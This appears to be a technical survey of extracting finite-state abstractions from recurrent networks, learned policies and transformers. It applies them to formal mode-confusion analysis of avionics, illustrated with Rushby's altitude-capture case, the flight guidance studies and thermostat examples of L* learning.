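# Extracting finite-state abstractions from learned controllers and sequence models

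## Finite-state machines, learned controllers and modes

A finite-state machine is a mathematical model of a system that is always in exactly one of a finite number of states and moves between them in response to inputs. A turnstile can be described this way, with the states "locked" and "unlocked", and so can the part of an autopilot that determines which flight mode is active. A neural network that steers a vehicle or continues a text comes with no such description. Its internal state at any moment is a list of real numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and training produces the rules for updating that list.

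Automaton extraction means building a finite-state machine that behaves like a given trained network. People can draw and read a small machine, and a program called a model checker can check all its states for unwanted situations. Aviation researchers have used such checks since the 1990s to look for mode confusion, in which a pilot thinks the automation is in one mode when it is in another. The same checks would be useful for a learned controller, whose mapping from observations to actions came from training, but they require a state machine, and nobody has written one for a learned controller.

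### Automata with and without outputs

The simplest finite-state machine is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which sorts sequences of symbols into accepted and rejected ones. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav) defines a DFA by five components: a finite alphabet $\Sigma$ of input symbols, a finite set $Q$ of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ that gives exactly one next state for every state and symbol. The DFA accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol.

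In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) taught a small network to recognize strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. A DFA for this language needs four states. Three accepting states record how many 0s the string so far ends with (none, one or two). A third consecutive 0 leads to the fourth state, which rejects and has no way out. A state summarizes the past by keeping only the information needed to determine which continuations to accept, so the automaton discards everything else about the string, including its length.

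Controllers have to produce actions, so a finite-state machine that represents one needs outputs. A Moore machine reads an input symbol, moves to the next state and produces the output assigned to that state. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) labels each state with an action in this way, which makes the machine a complete controller.

A Mealy machine attaches its outputs to the transitions instead, so the output depends on both the current state and the current input. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) describes the mode logic of a business-jet flight guidance system this way. Each simple mode is a machine with two states, "cleared" and "active". When the input "switch" arrives, a cleared mode becomes active and outputs "activated", while an active mode becomes cleared and outputs "deactivated". The full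 logic combines several such machines and reacts to fourteen events from the crew, the sensors and the flight management system. Every Mealy machine has a Moore equivalent, usually with more states (setting aside the output that a Moore machine gives before its first input), so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

### Policies and hidden states

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, call a controller a policy. A neural policy is a learned controller in the form of a neural network that takes observations as input and outputs actions. The simplest kind is a feedforward network, which has no memory and so computes each action from the current observation alone.

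A recurrent network has one. At every step it combines the new input $x_{t+1}$ with a vector $h_t$ left over from the previous step, and produces a new vector:

$$h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

A second function computes the output from that vector $h$, which is called the hidden state because it is internal to the network. The formula for $h$ has the same form as a DFA's transition function, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) covers both with one general definition of a "sequential machine". The network differs from a DFA in that its states form a continuous space of vectors rather than a finite set. A recurrent network is therefore already a state machine, but it has far too many states to list.

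Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, are harder to describe in terms of states. A standard transformer computes each output from the whole available sequence, using an operation called attention to weight the different positions. It doesn't pass a single state vector from one step to the next, so anyone who wants to describe its "state" has to choose what to count as one.

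### Abstraction

An abstraction turns a continuous space of hidden states $S$ into a finite machine. It consists of a map $p: S \to \{1, \dots, n\}$ that assigns each hidden state to one of $n$ abstract states, together with the transitions between those abstract states. The map divides $S$ into $n$ cells, one for each abstract state. Omlin and Giles found the transitions by starting from the network's initial vector, feeding in each symbol of the alphabet, and recording which cell the result fell in. They repeated this from every new cell until they found no more.

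This procedure's weakness is that it follows only one vector per cell. Two vectors in the same cell may go to different cells on the same input, and then the single arrow is wrong for one of them. Finer cells help but add states. Another remedy is to keep both arrows and accept a nondeterministic machine.

Abstract states can also be defined without examining the network's internals, by grouping input histories. Two histories belong to the same group if the network classifies them the same way whatever continuation is added to both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk sets out, a language has a DFA exactly when the number of groups is finite, and the groups are then the states of the smallest DFA. A given network may have infinitely many groups. As Weiss and colleagues point out, some recurrent architectures can count, and keeping an unbounded count requires infinitely many states.

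Extracting a DFA also requires reducing continuous inputs, such as temperatures or camera images, to a finite set of symbols, because a DFA has a finite alphabet.

### A thermostat with two modes

Consider a thermostat that switches the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and in between keeps doing what it was doing. One recurrent unit is enough to build it. Let $T$ be the temperature, let the heater be on whenever $h$ is positive, and let

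$$h_{t+1} = \tanh\big(100\,(h_t + 20 - T_{t+1})\big)$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the factor 100 pushes nearly every result against one end of that range. If $h$ is close to 1, it stays there until the temperature rises to about 21. If it is close to −1, it stays there until the temperature falls to about 19. (The exact switching points lie a few hundredths of a degree inside those limits.)

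If the heater starts off and the temperature readings are 18, 20, 22, 20, the heater turns on, stays on, turns off and stays off. The two readings of 20 have opposite results because, in the middle band, the output depends on memory of whether the heater was already on. A feedforward network that receives only the temperature can't do this, because it always gives the same output for the same reading.

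To extract a machine, call readings below 19 "cold", readings from 19 to 21 "middle" and readings above 21 "hot", and sort the hidden states by sign. The result is a Moore machine with two states:

| State | Output | Next state on cold | Next state on middle | Next state on hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | on | Heating | Heating | Idle |
| Idle | off | Heating | Idle | Idle |

Grouping by histories also gives two states, because the only thing that matters about the past is whether the last reading outside the middle band was cold or hot.

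The choice of input symbols and the sorting of hidden states by sign can both introduce errors. With only two symbols, "below 20" and "above 20", no deterministic machine could match the network, because from Idle, "below 20" would sometimes switch the heater on (at 18 degrees) and sometimes not (at 19.5). Sorting by sign also causes some errors. A hidden state of 0.1 counts as Heating, so the table keeps the heater on after any "middle" reading, but in the network a reading of 20.5 from that state turns it off. The network reaches such in-between values only when a reading falls within a few hundredths of a degree of 19 or 21, so the extracted machine matches the network on almost every run but not all of them, even though the network has only one unit.

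### The controller and the closed loop

So far we have described the thermostat without the room it heats. Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which the controller's actions change the plant and the plant's condition becomes the controller's next input. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) models such loops with a finite graph of "control modes", each with its own equation for the plant's continuous change. Its first example is a thermostat with nearly the same limits as ours. The temperature $x$ follows $\dot{x} = -0.1x$ with the heater off and $\dot{x} = 5 - 0.1x$ with it on. If switching happens exactly at 19 and 21, the room repeatedly cools from 21 to 19 in about 1.00 units of time and warms up again in about 0.67.

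The closed loop produces far fewer input sequences than the alphabet allows. With frequent readings, "cold" never directly follows "hot", because the room has to pass through the middle band. A machine built from recordings of the closed loop omits that sequence, but one extracted from the controller alone covers it, which matters when a sensor fails.

The loop can also hold memory that the controller lacks. A feedforward network that receives the heater's current status as a second input can reproduce the thermostat's behaviour exactly, because the heater's status stores the mode. Searching only the network's internals would therefore not reveal a remembered mode.

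### Modes, implicit and hidden

Heating and Idle are modes in the ordinary engineering sense. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) defines a mode as a "mutually exclusive set of system behaviors", a definition taken from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues. The system analysed in the paper has a written list of modes, which includes the lateral modes Roll Hold, Heading Hold, Navigation, Lateral Approach and Lateral Go Around, and the vertical modes Pitch, Vertical Speed, Altitude Hold and Altitude Select. The mode logic consists of the modes and the rules for moving between them. The list exists because engineers built the system around it. Each mode has one or more control laws, the formulas that compute the guidance, and the cockpit display shows which modes are active.

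Training a network does not require anyone to list or name its modes. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's actions score well. The network may still develop something that works like the thermostat's modes if switching between patterns of behaviour improves the score. An implicit mode is one that a trained network exhibits although no designer defined or named it.

Implicit modes in a network need a definition that doesn't rely on a designer's list. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, give one based on what the user sees, which is only the system's behavior. On their account, two modes are different only if the system may behave differently in the future. This is very close to grouping histories by their continuations, and it applies to neural networks as well as autopilots. Taken literally, it would yield an absurd number of modes, because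 two hidden states that differ in the sixth decimal may lead to slightly different actions later. Bredereke and Lankenau avoid this by reserving the word "mode" for descriptions already reduced to what matters for safety. So the number of implicit modes in a network depends partly on which differences the analyst decides to care about.

Joshi and colleagues call a mode operationally relevant if the system responds differently to operator or sensor inputs while in it. An operationally relevant mode is hidden if it is not annunciated, meaning that no display or sound tells the operator about it. This sense of "hidden" is unrelated to a network's hidden state. If the thermostat's panel shows only the temperature, both of its modes are hidden, because a person who reads 20 degrees can't tell from the panel whether the heater is running. Designed systems have hidden modes by oversight, but in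 a learned controller every implicit mode starts out hidden, since nobody can build an indicator for a mode that nobody has identified.

### From grammars to policies

Extraction began with toy languages. In 1989 Cleeremans and colleagues observed that the hidden states of a trained recurrent network fall into clusters, which can correspond to the states of the automaton behind the training data. Two papers at the same 1991 conference turned this observation into methods: *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, by Watrous and Kuhn, and *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Giles, Miller and colleagues. Giles and colleagues divided the range of each neuron into equal intervals and treated every combination of intervals as a candidate state. They tested the method on a random ten-state grammar that they had not looked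 at beforehand. The trained networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%. The extracted DFA, which they chose because it was small and turned up often, matched the grammar exactly.

Giles and colleagues counted it as a success when the extracted machine was better than the network. It was a success for learning grammars, but it would be a defect for safety analysis because the machine leaves out the network's mistakes. Those mistakes can also become more frequent as strings get longer. When Omlin and Giles trained networks on 1,000 strings, the average error was 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% on strings of 100. They attributed the increase to the network's internal version of the automaton becoming less stable on longer strings.

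The interval method also scales badly. Eight neurons with two intervals each give 256 cells, and a hundred neurons give about $10^{30}$. The exploration never visits most of these cells, but the method still couldn't handle modern networks. Interest revived in 2018, when Weiss and colleagues presented a method that queries the network and refines the partition of its state space only where the answers require it. In a reversal of the earlier aim, they wanted to describe the network with its errors included. Some of their networks had scored 100% in training and testing, yet the extracted machines were large and complicated where the intended language was simple, and revealed specific inputs that the networks got wrong.

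Late in the same year, *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), by Koul and colleagues, extended extraction from languages to control by obtaining Moore machines from recurrent policies that play Atari games. For Pong, the reduced machine had 4 states and 12 observation symbols and still reached the original policy's score of 21.

Two papers extended extraction to transformers in 2024. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* applied the question-based approach to transformers trained on regular languages, the kind a DFA can recognise. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* used one of the transformer's internal representation vectors in place of the hidden state that transformers lack. The paper describes the resulting state transitions as "more of a 'simulation'" than a true picture of how a transformer processes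 a formal language.

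## What formal mode-confusion analysis needs from a model

Reports of mode errors on automated flight decks began in the late 1980s. In *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter identifies the main contributors to these errors as poor feedback and inadequate mental models (operators' own pictures of how the system behaves). Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how well pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that stores a flight's route and guides the aircraft along it. Joshi and colleagues report that Sarter and Woods later found that most of the trouble arises in unusual situations under time pressure, such as an aborted takeoff.

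A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found 184 incidents involving mode awareness in NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. Miller and Potts (1999) report in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* that 74% of the errors involved vertical navigation. Joshi and colleagues also cite an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, in which 73% said they had selected a wrong mode by accident and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. None of these figures is a rate per flight, but they show that trained professionals lose track of modes even when the modes have names, displays and a manual.

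### An autopilot that did not level off

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, showed how a computer can search for this kind of confusion. The analyst writes the system as one finite-state machine and the operator's mental model as another, runs both on every possible sequence of events, and looks for a point where they don't match. Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

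The autopilot in the example has several pitch modes. In VERT SPD the aircraft climbs at a set rate, in IAS it climbs at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed, and in ALT HLD it holds its current altitude. The pilot can also arm an altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at the altitude set on a dial. Without an armed capture, the climb continues indefinitely. As the aircraft gets close to the target altitude, the autopilot enters another pitch mode, ALT CAP, by itself to level off smoothly, and disarms the capture as it does so.

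One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain pressed the IAS button as the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, and three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel, which switched the autopilot from ALT CAP to VERT SPD with no capture armed. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and he pressed ALT HLD. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that turning the wheel could now cancel the capture was that the word ALT had disappeared from one display window.

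Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables: the pitch mode $m$, which has four values, and $a$, which is on when the capture is armed. He leaves out altitude, speed and dial settings because only changes of mode matter here. The pilot's mental model needs just one variable, $c$, which is on when the pilot thinks a capture is in force. This pilot believes that the ALT button switches the capture on and off, and that otherwise it ends only when the aircraft reaches the target. Six rules move both machines:

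| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects IAS | $m$ becomes IAS | none |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | $m$ becomes VERT SPD | none |
| Pilot selects ALT HLD | $m$ becomes ALT HLD | none |
| Pilot presses ALT | $a$ switches | $c$ switches |
| Aircraft gets near the target | if $a$ is on, $m$ becomes ALT CAP and $a$ goes off | none |
| Aircraft arrives at the target | if $a$ is on or $m$ is ALT CAP, $m$ becomes ALT HLD and $a$ is off | $c$ goes off |

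The machines agree if the pilot believes in a capture exactly when the autopilot is set to make one. Rushby states this as an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach:

$$c = (a \lor m = \text{ALT CAP})$$

He then used Murφ, a program that applies the rules in every possible order and checks the invariant after each one. Murφ reproduced the captain's mistake in 0.24 seconds. The pilot presses ALT, so $a$ and $c$ are both on. When the aircraft gets near the target, $m$ becomes ALT CAP and $a$ goes off, but the invariant still holds because ALT CAP counts as a capture. The pilot then selects VERT SPD, which leaves $c$ on with nothing in the autopilot to stop the climb.

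Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analyzed the same incident by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot enters ALT HLD. When Rushby added this repair to his model, the search found a new disagreement. If the pilot arms a capture and then selects ALT HLD, the repaired autopilot cancels the capture while the pilot thinks it is still armed. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this case, though they had warned that their repair might violate other design goals.

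Rushby changed ALT HLD so that it suspends a capture instead of canceling it, and got a third error trace. In that trace, the pilot arms a capture, the aircraft gets near the target, and the pilot presses ALT again to cancel. Both $a$ and $c$ turn off, but the autopilot stays in ALT CAP and levels off anyway. Rushby then disabled the ALT button during ALT CAP, and the search found no errors, covering 7 states and 41 rule firings in 0.23 seconds. There are seven states because four pitch modes with the capture on or off make eight combinations, and ALT CAP without an armed capture can no longer occur. Six rules in each state, less one for the disabled button, make 41 firings.

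The check passes only if the pilot knows that pressing the button does nothing while the ALT rule is disabled. Rushby wrote the autopilot and the mental model into the same rules, so disabling the ALT rule also freezes $c$. But the pilot's mental model doesn't contain ALT CAP, so a pilot who pressed the button then would think the capture was off, and the invariant would fail again. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) mentions that another researcher, Buth, preferred a different tool partly because it supports a clear separation between the system and the mental model.

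Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can flip $c$ at any time, and errors appeared everywhere. He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, had the pilot reset $c$ to match the light before every action, and checked for agreement only after the pilot's actions. With these changes, the errors disappeared. A display is therefore part of the model, just as a mode is, and the analyst can test whether it helps.

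Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, draw the same case as two diagrams. The pilot's machine has three states: holding altitude, capture active, and neither. In the real machine, "capture active" consists of two states, one with the capture armed and one in ALT CAP. Merging them is the same kind of abstraction that extraction methods apply to hidden states, and it has the same side effect. Selecting VERT SPD from the merged state keeps or loses the capture depending on which of the two original states the autopilot was in. The pilot's diagram has only one arrow for this selection, and the missing second arrow is the automation surprise.

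### Definitions of mode confusion

Rushby's invariant refers to variables inside the autopilot. Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion, like modes, by visible behavior alone. Their definition uses "failures". A failure is a pair $(s, X)$, where $s$ is a sequence of events and $X$ is a set of events that the system may refuse after $s$. Let $M$ be the safety-relevant part of the user's mental model, and let $P$ be the safety-relevant behavior of the system in its environment, as the user's senses deliver it. Mode confusion occurs if and only if at least one of these conditions is false:

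$$\text{traces}(P) \subseteq \text{traces}(M), \qquad \text{failures}(P) \subseteq \text{failures}(M)$$

Here, traces are the event sequences that can happen. If the condition on traces does not hold, the user can perceive something the mental model rules out. If the condition on failures does not hold, something the user counts on may not happen.

Under this definition, ignorance is harmless as long as the user is aware of it. A user who knows that the system may do either of two things has both in $M$ and won't be surprised by either. The same is true when the system changes mode on its own, but the user must then keep every possible outcome in mind until some event shows which one occurred. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that there can be too many outcomes for this to be practical.

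Mode confusion also depends on what the user perceives. Bredereke and Lankenau's running example is an automated wheelchair whose sensors detect a wall behind it that the user probably doesn't notice. The user could know the control logic perfectly and still be confused when the wheelchair stops. They therefore separate confusion caused by faulty observation from confusion caused by faulty knowledge. They also identify a third cause, an error in reducing the user's knowledge to what matters for safety.

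Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also model the machine and the user's mental model separately. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Degani and Heymann combine the two models and search the result for "illegal" and "blocking" states, which indicate that mode confusion is possible. Rushby cites their study of an autopilot in service as a case where the pilot can't accurately predict what certain actions will do.

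Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion covers both the system and its environment, so physically impossible behavior doesn't count. Rushby's model, by contrast, allows an aircraft to arrive at its target before getting near it.

### Searching a design for error-prone features

It is also possible to look for trouble without writing down a mental model. Leveson and her colleagues compiled a list of six kinds of design feature that have historically led to mode confusion:

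| Design feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interpretation errors | The system gives the same entry different meanings, or shows different conditions in the same way, depending on the mode | A number entered in the wrong mode sets the wrong quantity |
| Inconsistent behavior | A control or function works differently in different modes | A button is a toggle in some modes only |
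| Indirect mode changes | The system changes mode without an instruction from the operator | The autopilot enters ALT CAP |
| Operator authority limits | The system restricts what the operator can command | A limit blocks a maneuver that an emergency requires |
| Unintended side effects | An action does more than the operator meant it to | Entering a new target value changes the mode |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The operator can't tell what state the system is in or what it is about to do | Two modes have the same display |

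In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues defined some of these in logic. Write $\delta(s, e)$ for the state that follows state $s$ when event $e$ occurs. An indirect mode change occurs when $e$ is not a crew input but $s$ and $\delta(s, e)$ have different modes. An ignored command, which they treat as a form of inconsistent behavior, occurs when $e$ is a crew input and the modes stay the same. Butler and colleagues used a theorem prover to try to prove that neither ever happens. They knew the proof would fail, and that each branch where it got stuck would describe a case. One such branch showed that when the flight director is off, an overspeed event turns it on and activates the ROLL and PITCH modes.

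These searches take little computation on a discrete machine. The flight guidance model that Lüttgen and Carreno checked has 242 states, each of which can receive any of 14 events, for a total of 3,388 transitions. A 1990s workstation searched them in under two seconds.

Some entries on Leveson's list cannot be found from the system's logic alone. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues write in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* that trying to analyze the altitude-capture case led Leveson's group to add a simple model of what the user expects. They built their user model for a partly invented flight management system, using an MD-11 pilot's guide as a source. In one scenario, the aircraft exceeds a speed limit during descent, and the system changes mode and levels the aircraft off. The pilot sees a message about the speed limit, but the flight mode display does not change.

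### The flight guidance study

Joshi and colleagues applied these ideas to the most detailed example here, a specification of a flight guidance system's mode logic. They distinguish verification from exploration. In verification, an engineer states a property that should be true and treats any counterexample as a mistake to correct. In exploration, the engineer states a property that is probably false, such as "the system never enters this mode", adds each counterexample to the property as an exception, and repeats this until the property is true. The exceptions then form a complete list of ways to enter the mode, which pilots and engineers can review.

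They did this for ROLL, a default mode that becomes active when another mode ends. The pilot never selects ROLL directly, so it is easy to enter by accident. The researchers began with nineteen known ways of entering it, some of which needed correcting. Under one rule, for example, pressing a certain switch while the mode display was off would activate ROLL. Using the tools, the researchers found that the system would go to heading mode instead if a pilot pressed the heading switch at the same moment. After correcting such cases, they tried to prove that no other way into ROLL existed. The proof failed and led them to two more, for a total of twenty-one. None was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had not managed to list them all.

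To find side effects, Joshi and colleagues worked out what each operator input does to each part of the system's state. The flight director switch was complicated. The cockpit has two flight directors, one on each side. If the mode display is off, pressing the switch turns the display on. If the display is already on, pressing the switch turns it off only when the flight director on the pilot's own side was on, the one on the other side is off, the autopilot is not engaged and there is no overspeed.

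Joshi and colleagues used the same rule to test for hidden modes, by checking whether the pilot can see everything that determines what the switch will do. The pilot has displays or alarms for all of these conditions except the state of the other flight director, which appears only on the copilot's side. If the pilot can't see it well enough there, the system has a hidden mode, though they thought this was probably not a significant source of confusion. They looked for ignored commands in a similar way, by trying to prove that every operator input changes something visible.

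They also proved that different modes always have different displays. For any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in which this side's guidance system is active,

$$\text{modes}(s_1) \neq \text{modes}(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{display}(s_1) \neq \text{display}(s_2)$$

The theorem compares two states that need not follow one another. The model checker's logic could not express that comparison, so the analysis used a theorem prover.

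This theorem is true even though the system has a hidden mode, because "modes" here means a list of variables that the researchers drew up, and the other side's flight director isn't on it. Two situations that differ only in that flight director count as having the same modes. So the theorem rules out duplicate displays only for modes that somebody has already identified, which is a serious restriction when the system is a neural network and its modes are implicit.

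### Limits that the authors admit

The operator in these analyses is hypothetical. Rushby acknowledges that there is no direct way to access a pilot's mental model and write it as a state machine, so he uses a plausible one, taken from training material or from natural expectations about how a button should work. He defends this by saying that he is looking for error-prone designs, not studying psychology. The defense is reasonable for that purpose, because it is useful to know that a design violates a simple expectation, no matter who holds it. But agreement with one postulated model doesn't show that real operators will avoid confusion. Rushby also says that his method can't detect problems that come from recalling the wrong mental model or from excessive demands on attention.

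More than twenty years later, *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reports that models of the environment and of the human are typically not readily available, and that human models are considerably harder to develop. Researchers also disagree about whether mode confusion is the right target. Hourizi and Johnson, cited by Bredereke and Lankenau, doubt that avoiding mode confusion alone would reduce crashes, because the underlying problem is that users fail to perceive enough to track the mode. Bredereke and Lankenau reply that their definition already includes this as faulty observation.

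The systems are also hypothetical, or nearly so. Rushby writes that he has no idea whether his rules match a real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. Joshi and colleagues used a representative specification and call their analysis partial. They found potential sources of confusion, and they leave it to pilots and human factors experts to decide which ones matter. So these studies show that the searches work on a given machine, but not how many real incidents the searches would have prevented.

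### Requirements on a model

For a machine extracted from a learned controller, the analyses above imply five requirements.

1. Its alphabet must contain the operator's actions, separate from sensor readings and other events. Without that separation, nobody can distinguish an indirect mode change from one that the operator asked for, or look for ignored commands at all.

2. Its outputs must include what the operator sees and hears. A controller's own outputs are usually commands to motors or control surfaces, so the analyst has to add the display to the machine. Both the test for hidden modes and the theorem about distinct displays compare the system's state with its displays.

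3. It must have every transition from every reachable state. "There is no other way into ROLL" is a claim about everything the system can do, and one missing arrow can make it false. Rushby's third trace depends on a pilot pressing the same button twice with the aircraft nearing its target in between, which a set of recorded flights might easily not contain.

4. People must be able to name its states. Rushby could write his invariant only because he knew which states of the autopilot amounted to a capture, and the lists that Joshi and colleagues produced are useful only if a pilot can read them. Rodriguez (2000), in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a thesis on the same project as the paper of that name, reports that human experts find most of the significant errors in complex specifications, ahead of automated tools. The number of states matters less. Rushby notes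 that explicit searches routinely cover tens of millions.

5. Where the machine is wrong, it should allow too much behavior and not too little. Rushby's rules permit physically impossible sequences, so his model is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes at least everything the real system can do. If a search finds no violation of a safety property in such a model, the real system has none either. The price is false alarms, which the analyst removes by adding detail. For the mental model, the safe direction is the opposite one: every extra behavior written into it is one that the analysis will no longer report as a surprise.

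Avionics engineers already have much of what this analysis needs, because they write mode logic as a discrete machine from the start. Joshi and colleagues describe theirs as consisting almost entirely of Boolean and enumerated variables, which is why model checking suited it so well. They used programs to translate the specification for the analysis tools. The model left out the control laws, which are continuous.

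Even in aviation, separating the mode logic from the control laws can hide something important. Butler and colleagues cite the crash of an Airbus A330 during a test flight at Toulouse in 1994. The autopilot had unexpectedly entered its altitude acquisition mode, the only mode without pitch protection. A model of the mode logic alone would show the transition but not the missing protection, so they argue that models must also include basic properties of the control laws. A neural network may not have this separation, because the same weights can determine both when behavior changes and what the behavior is.

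## Learning a state machine by querying a network

Anyone with a trained network can reset its hidden state and run it on any input sequence. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L\*, an algorithm in which a learner builds a DFA by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks for the output on one sequence, which can be found by running the network. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the machine gives the wrong output. If a DFA for the target exists, L\* finds the smallest one in time polynomial in its number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

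Running a network is enough to answer a membership query but not an equivalence query, which would require comparing two machines on infinitely many sequences. Most of the research on this kind of extraction is about what to use instead of equivalence queries.

### The observation table

L\* stores the answers in a table. Each row is labeled with a prefix, a sequence that leads to some state, and each column with a suffix, a continuation that may distinguish states. Each cell holds the output after the prefix followed by the suffix. L\* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state until a new suffix separates them. This is the grouping of histories by their continuations, restricted to a finite list of continuations.

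In the two-mode thermostat example, the heater is initially off, and the input symbols c, m and h stand for "cold", "middle" and "hot". To query the network, the analyst feeds in 18 degrees for each c, 20 for each m and 22 for each h. The table starts with the empty sequence ε as its only prefix and only suffix. Below the row for ε, L\* adds a row for each one-symbol extension to record where each input leads. Filling in these rows takes four queries, which show that the heater is off after ε, m and h, and on after c.

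A table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part, so that every transition has a destination. This one isn't closed, because "on" occurs only in the lower part. L\* therefore moves c to the upper part and queries its three extensions:

| Part of table | Prefix | Output (suffix ε) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | off | Idle |
| Upper | c | on | Heating |
| Lower | m | off | Idle |
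| Lower | h | off | Idle |
| Lower | cc | on | Heating |
| Lower | cm | on | Heating |
| Lower | ch | off | Idle |

The table is now closed. It must also be consistent, meaning that if two upper prefixes have the same row, their extensions by any one symbol must have the same row too. The two upper rows here differ, so the table is consistent. L\* turns each distinct upper row into a state and reads the transitions from the extensions. After seven membership queries, the hypothesis is the machine with Heating and Idle, with a transition for every input in both states.

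### A thermostat with a timer

Suppose the thermostat also switches off after five consecutive "middle" readings and then waits for the next "cold". It now needs six states: Idle, and five versions of Heating, one for each number of "middle" readings since the last "cold", from zero to four. None of the seven queries contains two "middle" readings in a row, so the answers are the same as before, and L\* proposes the same two-state machine.

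This is about the worst possible error for mode-confusion analysis. An occupant who believes the thermostat keeps heating throughout the middle band has a mental model identical to the two-state machine. An analyst comparing the two will find perfect agreement, even though the real heater turns off in a room at 20 degrees for no reason the occupant knows about.

Given the counterexample cmmmmm, L\* repairs the machine mechanically. In Angluin's version, it adds the sequence and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table. Now c and cmmmm have the same row, "on", but one more m leaves the heater on after c and turns it off after cmmmm. The table is inconsistent, so L\* adds the suffix m. The same check then adds mm, mmm and mmmm, which gives six different rows:

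| Prefix | ε | m | mm | mmm | mmmm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | off | off | off | off | off |
| c | on | on | on | on | on |
| cm | on | on | on | on | off |
| cmm | on | on | on | off | off |
| cmmm | on | on | off | off | off |
| cmmmm | on | off | off | off | off |

The complete table takes 82 distinct membership queries, which a computer can handle easily. Finding the counterexample is harder. No word of five symbols or fewer reveals the timer, and only one of the 729 six-symbol words does, cmmmmm, so a random six-symbol word has a 1 in 729 chance of exposing the difference. Longer words hardly help if the tester looks only at the final output, since the chance never rises above 1 in 486. If the tester looks at the output after every symbol, a random run of 1,000 readings would reveal this timer about three times in four. But if the timer took 50 readings instead of five, the shortest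 counterexample would be one word among about $2 \times 10^{24}$ of that length.

### Comparing two models of one network

Weiss and colleagues replaced the equivalence query with a search that uses the hidden states. Their program compares the current L\* hypothesis with a second machine, an abstraction of the hidden states built from cells as Omlin and Giles did. If the two machines disagree, at least one does not match the network, and the program can run the network to find out which.

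It explores both machines in parallel. If the network's output after some path differs from the hypothesis's output, that path is a counterexample and goes back to L\*. The less obvious case is when two paths, $w_1$ and $w_2$, arrive in the same cell of the abstraction but in different states of the hypothesis. L\* only proposes minimal machines, so some suffix $s$ must exist for which the hypothesis gives different outputs on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. The abstraction has to give the same output on both, because it can't tell the paths apart once they have met in a cell. The program then runs the network on both words:

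- If the hypothesis is wrong about either word, that word is a counterexample.
- If the hypothesis is right about both, the cell contains hidden states that the network treats differently. The program splits the cell using a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as it can between two groups of points.

Each ordinary split adds exactly one cell, which avoids the explosion in the number of cells that limited the interval method.

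On the thermostat with the timer, all hidden states start in a single cell. The paths ε and c both lead there, although the hypothesis puts them in different states, Idle and Heating. The network's outputs match the hypothesis for both paths, so the program splits the cell. Suppose the split separates all the "on" vectors from all the "off" vectors. The exploration reaches the "on" cell by c and goes no further, because cm leads back to the same cell. Both machines now have two states and agree, but neither contains the timer.

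Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two machines doesn't guarantee agreement with the network. They take two precautions against stopping too early. The first split cuts along up to ten dimensions at once, giving as many as 1,024 cells, and the program tries extra sample words before it accepts a hypothesis. When they removed these precautions in tests on randomly generated languages, most runs stopped at about two states, and the resulting machines agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of words.

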